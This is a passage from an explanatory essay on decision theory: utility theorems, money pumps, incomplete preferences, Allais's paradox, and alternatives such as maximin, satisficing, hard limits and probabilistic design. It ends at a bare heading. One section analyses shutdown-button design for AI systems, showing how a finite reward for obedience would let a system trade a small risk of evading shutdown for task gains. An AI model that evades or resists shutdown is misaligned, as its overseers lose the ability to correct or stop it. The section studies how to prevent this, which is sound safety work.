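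A more cautious manager might give up a guaranteed 15 only for at least an 80% chance of the best result. The utility of 15 would then be 0.8, and the theorem would apply equally well to this manager. The proof turns comparisons into numbers, but the comparisons must come from elsewhere, for instance from asking the manager.

Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Their preferences are complete because, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and the other three axioms follow from the arithmetic of averages. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) emphasises this "if and only if" structure. An agent that breaks even one axiom therefore has no utility function whose expected value it maximises.

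### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities were known, as they are with dice. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to construct both a probability for every event and a utility function from preferences alone. Suppose we offer an agent a prize on one of two conditions, either that a component is short-lived, or that a ball drawn from an urn is red. If 20 of the 100 balls are red and the agent doesn't mind which condition we use, it treats a short life as 20% probable. Savage's method doesn't require an urn, because his axioms ensure that the agent can divide the world into ever smaller events that it considers equally probable.

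Savage can separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities because he assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever event occurs. This assumption would be false if the prize for rain were an umbrella, which is worth more when it rains.

His axioms also exclude some common preferences. Gustafsson describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win 100 dollars on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

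People also often cite Bruno de Finetti's theorem about bets in support of probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a short life a probability of 20% and a long life 70%, with no other outcome possible, and sells bets that pay 1 at prices of 0.2 and 0.7. Someone who buys both bets pays 0.9 and is certain to receive 1. De Finetti proved that an agent is safe from such guaranteed losses exactly when its numbers obey the rules of probability. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so it cannot show that the agent must have utilities.

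### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald started from losses instead of preferences. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose there are two states and four options, and let q be the probability of state 1:

| Option | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Expected loss | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
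| K | 1 | 4 | 4 − 3q | q is at least 2/3 |
| L | 2 | 2 | 2 | q is between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| M | 4 | 1 | 1 + 3q | q is at most 1/3 |
| N | 3 | 3 | 3 | never |

L dominates N, so N is never best. Every other option is best under some initial probability. Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. Under suitable conditions, the undominated options are those that minimise expected loss for some prior.

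In Wald's setting, an option can be a whole rule for responding to evidence. The factory's test allows four such rules. Counting only the loss from wrong labels, with 50 for a long-lived component and 500 for a short-lived one, their expected losses in the two states are:

- (0, 500) for always using label 0
- (50, 0) for always using label 1
- (10, 100) for following the test
- (40, 400) for doing the opposite of what the test suggests

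Following the test dominates doing the opposite. Each of the three remaining rules, including following the test, is best for some range of prior probabilities. The best rule changes at priors of 2.4% and 28.6%, and a free test is worth using between those two values.

The theorem also covers random choices. If only K, M and a fifth option with losses of (2.8, 2.8) were available, no single option would dominate another. But tossing a coin to choose between K and M has expected losses of (2.5, 2.5), which is better in both states, so no prior makes the fifth option best. Someone who accepts this reasoning already judges a coin toss by its average loss, so the theorem assumes part of the expected utility rule rather than deriving all of it.

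An agent can also avoid dominated options and still choose one with a much higher expected loss than another. If the agent is 99% sure of state 1, M has an expected loss of 3.97, compared with 1.03 for K. M is still undominated, because it is the best option if state 2 occurs.

Most importantly for the origin of utilities, Wald took the losses as given and derived the prior. Doubling every loss in state 2 would leave N as the only dominated option and change only the limits in the last column, from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/5 and 1/2. So we can't learn from the theorem how bad an error in state 2 is, or why.

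### Money pumps

The argument still depends on accepting the axioms, and the usual reason for accepting them is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson gives the example of an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. The academic prefers this to an associate professorship at 5,500, and that to an assistant professorship at 6,000, because each step up in rank is worth a slightly lower salary. But the academic also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the difference in pay is now large enough to outweigh rank. The dean charges 20 dollars for each exchange and moves the academic from the full professorship to the assistant, then to the associate, and then back to the full, so the academic pays 60 dollars to end up with the original offer.

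This version works only on someone who treats each exchange as the last. The online question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises this objection, and Gustafsson agrees that an agent which foresees the later offers can stop in time. He therefore designed another series of offers. Call the contracts A, B and C, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent holds A, and the series ends as soon as it accepts something:

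1. It can pay a small fee to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, it can exchange A for B.
3. If it refuses again, it can exchange A for C.

At the last offer, the agent would take C. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, it is therefore choosing between B and paying a fee for A, and it prefers A by enough to pay. It pays because it foresees its own later choices, although it could have kept A without the fee by refusing every offer. An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid this only by sticking to a plan that it will later prefer to abandon.

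Continuity has weaker support. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay a fixed fee to eliminate any risk of death, so an exploiter could collect the same fee however small he made the risk. But the exploiter does remove a risk in return, so Gustafsson calls this only "almost" a money pump. An agent like this may still have consistent preferences, with survival as an absolute priority and candy as a secondary concern, but it can't put both on a single scale of ordinary numbers.

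### The dispute over completeness

The most contested axiom is completeness, which requires that an agent comparing two options either prefer one or be indifferent between them. An agent that does neither has a preferential gap. An agent can take an option because it prefers it, because it is indifferent, or because it has no way to compare the two. A mail filter that deletes a message therefore hasn't necessarily preferred deleting it to keeping it, although completeness is often defended on the ground that an agent has to act and at least implicitly prefers whatever it does.

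If an agent is indifferent between two options, making one even slightly worse leads it to prefer the other, whereas an agent with a preferential gap between them may still prefer neither.

Suppose the factory's managers can't decide whether to count the trouble to customers. If they leave it out, a wrong label on a short-lived component costs 500 more than the right one, as before. If they include it, the wrong label costs 1,000 more. They agree to prefer a label only when it is better under both tables. The two thresholds are 1/11 and 1/21, so they have no preference when the probability that a component is short-lived is between about 4.8% and 9.1%. At 7%, label 0 is ahead by 11.5 under the first table, and label 1 is ahead by 23.5 under the second. If the managers were indifferent, adding a charge of 5 to either label would make them prefer the other, but the tables still disagree after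 the charge. The managers therefore neither prefer one label nor are indifferent, which violates completeness.

Someone might be able to exploit the managers' preferences. Let A be label 0 for this component, B label 1, and A− label 0 with a useless inspection that costs 5. The managers can choose A immediately or send the component to a second station, where they must choose between B and A−. They don't prefer A to B, so they may send it on. They don't prefer B to A− either, so at the second station they may choose A− and end up paying 5 for nothing.

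But their preferences don't require this, and they can avoid it by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. At the second station they have turned down A, so they rule out A− and choose B.

The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows the offers in advance, can predict its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. If the policy rules out an option because it is worse than A, and the agent likes the remaining option even less, then both options are worse than A. An agent with foresight would therefore have kept A.

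Gustafsson agrees that the two-station case is not a convincing way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may only end up trading B for A. But he rejects using past options to settle the later choice. He assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. At the second station A is no longer available, and he thinks its past availability matters no more than a sunk cost. He concludes that choosing A− there is not irrational, so the mistake must have been to send the component on. From this he derives the rule that an agent shouldn't refuse an option if it may later end up with a worse version of it and can't end up with anything it prefers.

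With this rule he can construct a pump that forces the agent to pay. The agent holds A and receives four offers, one after the other, until it accepts one:

1. A with a fee of 1
2. A with a fee of 2
3. B
4. B with a fee of 1

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A for free. At the fourth offer, it may accept or refuse. Refusing the third might therefore leave it with B and a fee, so a cautious agent must accept the third offer and take B. At the second offer, it then chooses between B and A with a fee of 2, and may take either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost it 2, so a cautious agent must pay 1 at the first offer.

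An agent that follows the policy pays nothing. If it has refused B, it won't accept B with a fee, and if it has refused to pay 1 for A, it won't pay 2. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to B or to A without a fee. A without a fee is better than A with a fee, and B is not worse, so the agent refuses the first offer.

The dispute therefore depends on whether to accept separability. Gustafsson's best argument for it is that an agent that sticks to an old plan would have to act against what it now prefers, all things considered. This is a serious objection to someone with cyclic preferences who resolves to refuse every offer. It has much less force against an agent with a preferential gap, which has no preference between the remaining options and can use any tie-breaker, including one that depends on the past. Gustafsson replies that even being certain of its tie-breaker doesn't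 help such an agent, because departing from it still wouldn't be irrational. Even if he is right, a designer can program the agent to follow the tie-breaker.

Some defenders of completeness reply that such an agent's preferences are complete as far as anyone can see from its behaviour, which is all the theorems are about. Once it has given up A for B, it behaves as if B were at least as good as A. This is right for a single series of offers, but it fails when the agent starts afresh. The managers may choose B over A today, then choose A− over B tomorrow, when they have a new component and no memory of earlier offers. A table that fits both choices must give B at least the utility of A, and A− at least the utility of B. It must therefore give A− at least the utility of A, but the managers always choose A over A−, so no fixed table fits all their choices.

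A comment on the essay *There are no coherence theorems*, which denies that any theorem establishes completeness, replies more bluntly. The commenter objects that the theorems obviously exist and concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems quite reasonable. The commenter also challenges the essay's author to describe a highly intelligent and useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't seem foolish. The first objection is largely about terminology. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated options, and Wald's does but assumes numerical losses, which are already completely ordered. The challenge is fairer. Although the factory is not a powerful AI system, its managers' behaviour is not foolish.

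Recent work in philosophy and psychology gives further reasons for doubt. Philosophers often infer gaps in preferences from cases where a small improvement to one option fails to break a tie. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which this inference is valid. They conclude that such cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and that if they are, the fault arguably lies with complete preferences. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that the principle that choices should not depend on how options are described presupposes complete preferences. If a patient can't compare two treatments, a description that draws attention to pain may reasonably settle the choice.

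None of this affects a program that calculates with a single table, because its preferences are complete by construction. Gustafsson compares complete preferences to a pocket calculator, which has a method for finding any sum when needed instead of storing them all. The dispute concerns agents without such a method. Giving up completeness doesn't necessarily mean giving up utilities, since the managers have two tables instead of one and someone had to supply both.

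### Allais's choices and independence

The standard objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to choose between L1 and L2, and then between L3 and L4:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 1 million dollars | 1 million | 1 million |
| **L2** | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| **L3** | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| **L4** | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

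Many people choose L1 over L2 because it is certain, and L4 over L3 because its prize is much larger and its chance of winning is only slightly smaller. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of 1 million be 1, and that of 5 million be v. In each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so it cancels. Preferring L1 to L2 then requires 0.11 > 0.10v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring L4 to L3 requires v to be above 1.1, so no utilities fit both choices.

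In *Utilities*, Porta Mana and Mæland reply that such examples describe the results wrongly. They imagine a gambler who prefers an even chance of losing 10,000 dollars to a 90% chance of winning 100. The gambler cares only about thrill and risk. Whatever the outcome, only the first bet provides them. The choice looks absurd if utility depends on money, but it maximises expected utility once we describe the results correctly.

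One can make the same reply to Allais. Winning nothing with L2 means having given up a certain million, which may be far worse than winning nothing with L4. If the utility of this result is −k, L1 is better than L2 when 0.10v < 0.11 + 0.01k. If v is 1.2, k must be above 1, so the regret must be worse than losing the million itself. If v is 1.5, k must be above 4. Some people may feel this much regret, but that is a lot to attribute to everyone who chooses L1 and L4. A company that uses software to choose between investments would probably not want it to count regret at all.

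The reply also needs a limit on how finely results can be described, because fine enough descriptions could make almost any pattern of choices look consistent. Gustafsson sets one by treating two results as the same whenever a rational agent must be indifferent between them. But then we have to judge what it is reasonable to care about before we can tell whether anyone has violated an axiom.

Porta Mana and Mæland go further and say that the supposed counterexamples contain logical inconsistencies. That is too strong, because there is a consistent rule that produces Allais's choices even if only money matters. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes to start from the worst result and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For three results, from the worst, x₁, to the best, x₃, the risk-weighted utility is

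u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or x₃)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(x₃)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, and the agent is cautious. With v = 2, L1 has a value of 1 and L2 has a value of 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the agent chooses L1. L3 has a value of 0.0121 and L4 has a value of 0.02, so it chooses L4.

Gustafsson gives a money pump for these preferences too. A coin toss gives the agent L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After the toss, it can pay 2 dollars to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, and it would do so in either case. But before the toss, it has a 5% chance of 5 million, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. An agent that foresees this will pay 1 dollar before the toss to avoid the later offers, even though it could refuse them for free.

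This pump relies on separability but not on completeness. The agent could decide before the toss to refuse both exchanges, and then keep to that decision. But Gustafsson's objection applies fully here, because the agent does prefer to exchange after the toss. A designer could still avoid the pump by having a system evaluate whole plans once, at the start, and carry out the best one. The case for independence is therefore stronger than the case for completeness, but neither is conclusive.

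Buchak's rule still requires the designer to supply the full table of utilities, and someone must also choose the function r. Changing r from p² to p would change the decision between L1 and L2.

### Testing a record of choices

The axioms concern preferences between all conceivable prospects, but in practice we see only a limited number of choices. Andrews therefore recommends theorems that apply to finite records. One of them, by Sydney Afriat, concerns purchases. Suppose a program has 10 to spend on two goods. When they cost 2 and 1, it buys four of the first and two of the second. When they cost 1 and 2, it buys two of the first and four of the second. Each time, the other combination would have cost only 8. If more is better, each purchase shows that the program prefers the combination it bought to the other one, so no utility function fits both purchases. Afriat proved that if a record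 contains no such contradiction, either between two purchases or through a longer chain of them, some utility function fits it.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is 1 for a consistent record and 0.8 for this one, because the contradiction disappears if we ignore alternatives that cost 80% of the budget or more. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found averages above 0.997 for the language model GPT-3.5, in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. People scored lower in comparable experiments. But the tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so contradictions had little chance to appear. Tak and colleagues (2026), also cited by Andrews, tested several language models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer in models that reasoned more before answering.

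Andrews proposes using such tests in training, with a penalty for inconsistent answers. Nobody would have to label the right answers, because the tests only compare a model's answers with each other. For the same reason, the penalty can't teach a model which utility function to have. A model with a terrible utility function could pass every test, so Andrews concludes that developers still need other ways to evaluate and train it.

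### The claim that the theorems support

If an agent's preferences between prospects are complete, transitive, independent and continuous, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the prospect the agent prefers. The function is unique except for its zero and unit. If the preferences violate any of these four axioms, no such function exists. With further axioms, Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. By Wald's theorem, if the losses are already given, every undominated option is best under some prior.

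Porta Mana and Mæland make a stronger claim, that only a faulty decision can do without utilities. This is well supported for agents with cyclic preferences and less well supported for those who make Allais's choices. It fails for the managers with two tables, who have no single utility function but never pay for something they could have had for free.

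## Deciding by rules, limits or targets instead of utilities

Designers often use methods with no table of utilities. A system can guard against the worst case, accept the first result that is good enough, stay within a limit, or imitate an ideal pattern of behaviour. Each method contains some judgement of what is good or bad, but it's less clear that a utility function would lead to the same choices. For now, a utility function means a set of numbers assigned to results, as in the factory's table.

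### Maximin

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes the maximin rule as one of the classical ways to choose. The agent ignores probabilities, assumes that each option will lead to its worst possible outcome, and picks the option whose worst outcome is best.

In the factory, the worst result of label 0 is −335 and the worst result of label 1 is −35, so the rule gives label 1 to every component that could be short-lived. This is the right choice when the probability that a component is short-lived is 20%, but at 1%, label 0 has an expected utility of 11.5 and label 1 has −33, so following the rule lowers utility by an average of 44.5 per component.

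Maximin needs only the order of the results, so replacing −335 with −36 or minus a million would not change its choice. But someone still has to judge that a short-lived component in the wrong device is worse than a long-lived one, and to decide which outcomes count as possible. If a component with label 1 had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that costs 400, the rule would switch to label 0 for every component.

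If the right label is better than the wrong one for both kinds of component, any table of utilities makes label 0 the better choice whenever the chance of a short life is below some threshold above zero. Under maximin, label 0 is better only when a short life is impossible, so no such table fits maximin's choices. Maximin breaks the axiom of continuity, because under it a gamble between 15 and −335 is worse than a certain −35, however small the chance of −335.

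A table may still fit a limited record of choices. For example, if the classifier never gives a probability below 0.1%, a table in which errors on short-lived components count more than 999 times as much as other errors always leads to label 1.

Some versions of maximin do use probabilities. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, mention later work that derives the rule from axioms, including a 1989 article by Gilboa and Schmeidler. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version, the agent has a set of probabilities instead of one, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the factory knows only that the probability of a short life is between 5% and 20%, the lowest expected utility is −55 for label 0 and −25 for label 1, so it picks label 1. If the range is 1% to 5%, the figures are −2.5 and −33, so it picks label 0. This version still needs the full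 table of utilities.

### Satisficing

Simon objected that the classical rules require an agent to attach a definite value to every possible result and rank all of them consistently. He saw no evidence that people do this in complicated situations. He proposed a simpler evaluation, in which a result counts as 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The agent then looks for an option whose possible results are all satisfactory. This method is now called satisficing, and the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results is called the aspiration level.

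Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. The offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This is Simon's reply to the possible objection that a rational seller would rather have 25,000 dollars than 16,000, although both are satisfactory.

In that case an aspiration level can even maximise expected utility. Suppose every offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars, and waiting for another one costs 1,250. A seller with an offer of 15,000 has a 50% chance of getting a better one next time, by 2,500 on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 1,250, which equals the cost. A seller who cares only about the expected net amount should accept the first offer of at least 15,000.

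Without such a calculation, someone has to choose the level directly, and the choice matters. For a component with a 20% probability of being short-lived, the factory would get these results:

| Lowest gain that is good enough | Label that guarantees it | Label most likely to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Neither | 1 (20% against 0%) |
| 0 | Neither | 0 (80% against 20%) |
| −50 | 1 | 1 (100% against 80%) |
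| −400 | Both | Both |

The middle column follows Simon's procedure, which amounts to maximin with values of 1 and 0. He acknowledges that it may find no option, or several. The last column maximises expected utility for a table of ones and zeros, and it always gives an answer, though sometimes a tie. With a level of 0, that table matches the default in the course's software.

Aspiration levels can also change. Giarlotta and Petralia describe a seller who raises the acceptable price after several offers just below it and lowers it after a series of poor ones. A fixed utility for money can explain this if the offers taught the seller what to expect from later buyers, but not if the seller expects the same offers as before and has become content with less.

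Simon also allows for several criteria, with a minimum for each. The factory's managers could set one minimum for profit and another for customer satisfaction, without deciding how much profit a satisfied customer is worth. They would still have to choose both minimums, and perhaps lower one if no option met both.

### Hard limits and strict priorities

Some limits are ordinary decision thresholds. If the factory forbids label 0 whenever the probability of a short life is above 1%, and uses it otherwise, it acts as if wrongly using label 0 were 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. A limit works differently when the options also differ in other ways.

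Suppose the factory accepts no production plan with more than a 1% risk of fire, and picks the most profitable plan within that limit. It then makes these two choices:

- It prefers a profit of 1 with a 0.9% risk to a profit of 0 with a 0.1% risk, because both plans are within the limit.
- It prefers a profit of 1 with a 0.9% risk to a profit of 1,000 with a 1.1% risk, because the second plan exceeds the limit.

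If a fire subtracts h from the utility of a plan and each unit of profit adds 1, the first choice requires 0.008h to be less than 1, so h must be below 125. The second requires 0.002h to be more than 999, so h must be above 499,500, and no value of h fits both. In an expected utility, an extra 0.2 percentage points of fire risk lowers the total by the same amount whether or not it takes the plan over a limit.

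The limit also breaks continuity. A plan with a profit of 1,000 and a risk of exactly 1% is acceptable, and better than the plan with a profit of 1 and a 0.9% risk. But any gamble between the 1% plan and the plan with a 1.1% risk exceeds the limit, even if the chance of getting the riskier plan is tiny.

Whether a plan is within the limit depends on when its risk is assessed and how many decisions the limit covers. If a coin toss decides whether the factory runs the 1.1% plan or stays closed, the risk before the toss is 0.55%, which is within the limit. If the toss then selects the plan, the risk is 1.1%, which is above it. A hundred separate decisions with a 0.9% risk each are also within the limit, but their combined risk is about 60%. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether it covers one decision, a year or the life of the factory.

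A strict priority order goes further than a limit. The system compares two options by the most important criterion and uses the next one only if they tie. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose this for AI systems that people must be able to switch off. Such a system should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the button press, and should otherwise do its task well. They argue that obedience must be worth infinitely more than the task to make evading a shutdown unacceptable. They therefore use lexicographic utilities, which are lists of numbers that the system compares in order.

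A single large number can't replace such a list in general. If the task is worth at most 100 points, giving 101 points for obedience is enough to put obedience first when the results are certain. But a 0.5% risk of disobedience lowers the expected score by only about half a point, so the system would accept that risk for a slightly better result on the task. With a larger number, the system would still accept smaller risks.

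Strict priority has the opposite weakness. Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk of disobedience, so the system would give up the whole task to reduce that risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. A designer can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but deciding how small is again a judgement about how much the task matters.

### Ideal distributions

Engineers who design control systems sometimes state their goals as probabilities. In fully probabilistic design, they describe how often each combination of actions and results would ideally occur. *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020) contrasts this with writing a reward function. One part of the ideal describes how the system should develop, and the other describes which actions are preferable. The ideal can also include constraints, according to *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic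 control* (2019).

The agent then makes the actual probabilities as similar as possible to the ideal ones. Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, give the standard measure of dissimilarity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the actual distribution and q the ideal one, it is the average of log(p/q), where the average uses the actual probabilities. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm gives

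divergence = −(average of log q) − (entropy of p)

The entropy of p is the average of −log p, and it measures how unpredictable the behaviour is. The agent therefore maximises the sum of this entropy and the average of log q. The average of log q is an expected utility, with log q as the utility of each combination.

Suppose that, in the factory's ideal distribution, a long-lived component is twice as likely to have label 0 as label 1, and a short-lived one is 1,024 times as likely to have label 1 as label 0. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios give a wrong label a penalty of 1 for a long-lived component and 10 for a short-lived one, the same ratio as in the factory's table. At a 20% probability of a short life, the expected penalty is lower for label 1 than for label 0 by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

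But the agent doesn't always choose label 1, because the entropy term rewards variety. The best policy chooses at random, with label 1 about 2.3 times (2 to the power of 1.2) as likely as label 0. It therefore picks the worse label about 30% of the time, which costs the factory about 18 per component on average. Raising both ratios in the ideal to the tenth power keeps the error costs at ten to one but increases label 1's lead from 1.2 to 12, making it 4,096 times as likely as label 0. The ideal determines both the relative costs of errors and how consistently the agent avoids them.

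No table of utilities for labels and outcomes makes choosing randomly between two labels better than choosing either one. Entropy can also reverse a preference between results. If the ideal is to stay dry on 90% of walks, a route with a 90% chance of staying dry has a divergence of 0 from that ideal, and a route that is always dry has a divergence of 0.15. The agent therefore takes the first route and gets wet on one walk in ten, although its ideal makes staying dry nine times as probable as getting wet.

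A designer can easily write values into the ideal by accident. Deciding that 99% of each kind of component should get the right label makes both errors equally bad. Giving errors an ideal probability of zero makes every label that might be wrong infinitely bad, so the method can no longer compare the labels.

The designer also has to choose the measure of dissimilarity. Kungurtsev and Russo replace the usual measure with a family of measures whose index changes how much rare events count. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) describes a broader approach that adds a cost term for requirements the ideal might not capture, and this term puts an explicit utility back into the calculation.

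### The practical case for simpler methods

These methods can be useful even where they depart from expected utility, partly because they need fewer numbers. A problem with ten options and ten outcomes has a table of 100 entries, whereas satisficing needs only a yes or no for each. Satisficing can also shorten the search. Simon experimented with two chess positions in which sixteen moves, eight by each player, allowed about 10²⁴ variations. He could reduce the lines of play to fewer than 100 by looking for clearly won positions instead of giving every position a precise value.

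Limits are also easier to check. An inspector can count how often the factory used label 0 above a given probability without knowing the costs of refunds and repairs. To check whether the factory maximised expected utility, the inspector would need the whole table of utilities and reasons to trust it.

A limit can also reduce the loss from an error in the utility table. Suppose someone enters −33 instead of −335. The threshold rises from 9.1% to about 20%, and near the new threshold the factory loses about 61 per component by choosing label 0. If a separate rule forbids label 0 above 10%, the loss is at most 5 per component. This works only because 10% is close to the right threshold. With a limit of 0.1%, the factory would lose up to about 49 per component by having to choose label 1 for components that are almost certainly long-lived.

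### The objection that every behaviour maximises some utility

So far it has seemed that some methods have no utility function. An opposite objection is that every behaviour has one, so the claim that decisions use utilities is empty. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. For any history h of what has happened so far, and any action a,

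U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns 1 at every step by doing what it does anyway, and any other policy earns less. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) has a similar version, in which the utility function rates the actual history above all others.

This would work for a program that alternates between labels 0 and 1 without examining the components. It would also work for the academic who paid 60 dollars over a series of contract exchanges and ended up with the original contract. A utility function that values exactly that series makes the payments worthwhile.

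Shah disputes the argument that any sufficiently intelligent AI system must pursue goals because it would otherwise make inconsistent choices. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reply as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function doesn't imply having a goal. One could answer that all behaviour is goal-directed, but AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that having goals in this sense could not imply any danger, since some behaviour is harmless. Similarly, if every possible program maximises some utility, knowing that a program does so doesn't help a designer choose between programs.

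Shah's construction is correct, but it builds the utility function from a policy that is already known, so a designer can't use it to find out which label a component should get.

The claim stops being trivial if we decide what utility may depend on before we see the choices. Suppose it may depend only on the label and on whether the component is short-lived. The difference between the two labels' expected utilities then changes linearly with the probability that the component is short-lived, so it can cross zero only once. A program that chooses label 1 at 20%, label 0 at 30% and label 1 again at 40% can't be maximising expected utility with any utilities of this kind, unless the labels tie at every probability. If utility may also depend on the component's serial number, some set of utilities will fit any choices. For the same reason, we need to limit how the results in Allais's example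 may be redescribed.

Observing choices between gambles also helps. Shah notes that most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern probabilities. Without uncertainty, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking, and we can always construct one by placing the history the agent chose above the others.

How strict the restriction should be is a matter of judgement. If utility may depend only on profit, a manager who cares about customers will wrongly count as inconsistent. The people responsible for a designed system can at least settle this in advance by listing the results that matter.

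AI Impacts offers a different reply, based on how agents are likely to change. An agent that loses things it values through inconsistent choices has some reason to become more consistent, and it will probably do so by adjusting its existing preferences. For instance, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. This prediction is plausible, but it applies only to agents that already have preferences, notice their losses and are able to change. AI Impacts admits that the pressure to become consistent may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

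Once the relevant results are fixed in this way, the first claim about utilities is false for maximin, many hard limits, strict priority orders and fully probabilistic design. Value judgements are harder to avoid than utility functions, because a designer who uses one of these methods still has to decide which outcome is worst, how much risk is acceptable, what comes first or how an ideal system would behave. The program that alternates between labels avoids even these judgements, but the factory therefore has no reason to think its labels are any good.

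## Why some utilities cannot be derived from others

The factory's −335 is a derived utility, an average over what may happen after a short-lived component goes into the wrong device. Suppose the device fails in 70% of cases, which costs the factory 500, and works anyway in the other 30%, which earns it 50. Then

0.7 × (−500) + 0.3 × 50 = −350 + 15 = −335

This calculation starts from two other utilities, and we can ask where those come from. The 500 might be a refund of 440 plus a cost of 60 to collect the broken device. The sales contract sets the amount of the refund, but not how bad it is for the factory to lose that money. The manager might explain that money pays wages and dividends, that the owners want dividends to support their families, and that they want their families to live well. If asked why they want that, the owners would probably have no further answer.

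### The regress argument

The general argument has seven steps:

1. A program that maximises expected utility calculates with utilities.
2. The program or its designers may have calculated some of these utilities from others.
3. Nobody can calculate a utility from itself, either directly or through a chain of other utilities.
4. Every calculation has a finite number of steps.
5. Every chain of calculations therefore starts from at least one utility that nobody calculated from other utilities.
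6. Facts and probabilities alone do not determine a utility.
7. Somebody therefore has to put in the utilities from which the chains start.

Step 5 follows by counting. If there are ten utilities, and tracing one back never reaches the same utility twice, the tracing must end after at most nine steps.

Step 3 holds even when values support each other. Suppose the factory values its reputation only because it brings in orders, and values orders only because they improve its reputation. The two utilities must then be equal, but they could equal any number. Adding probabilities makes each utility an average of others, which doesn't solve the problem. An average can be as high as the highest number in it only if all the numbers are equal. So if every utility in a group is an average of others in the group, and each depends at least indirectly on all the rest, they must all be the same. A program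 with only these utilities would be indifferent between all its options. An endless chain in which each utility equals the next also allows the utilities to be any number.

Some programs solve circular equations, but those equations include a value from outside the circle. For example, if a machine earns 1 per day and has a 90% chance of still running the next day, the value V of a running machine satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so V is 10. The outside value here is the daily earnings, and if they were 0, V would be 0.

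A competitor who wants a factory to go bankrupt could agree with its manager about every refund, repair and probability, and still reverse the sign of every utility. No fact about the components would show that the competitor is wrong. A program can observe what people choose, but to infer what they value it needs an assumption about how their choices relate to their values.

### Aristotle and Hume on ends

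The argument is much older than decision theory. Aristotle observes in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people make bridles for riding, and that military riding serves strategy, which aims at victory. He argues that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and all our desires would be "empty and vain".

The argument allows for different chains to end in different values. Aristotle seeks a single chief good in that chapter, but he later allows that there may be several final ends. He also notes that we choose some things, such as honour and pleasure, both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. A utility can likewise be partly derived and partly stipulated. The factory might value a satisfied customer at 150, of which 120 comes from expected later orders and 30 from the managers' wish to treat customers well. Only the 30 is stipulated, and the designer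 must not count the later orders twice.

The philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, gives the example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. The man can't give a reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs his health to work, his work to earn money, and money for pleasure, but he can't give a reason for wanting pleasure either.

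Hume also argues for step 6. In his view, we can use reason to learn what an action will lead to, but if we didn't care about the result, we wouldn't care about the means to it either. Likewise, if every result has the same utility c, every option has an expected utility of c, whatever the probabilities, so better predictions can't make one option preferable until at least two results differ in utility.

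### Decision trees

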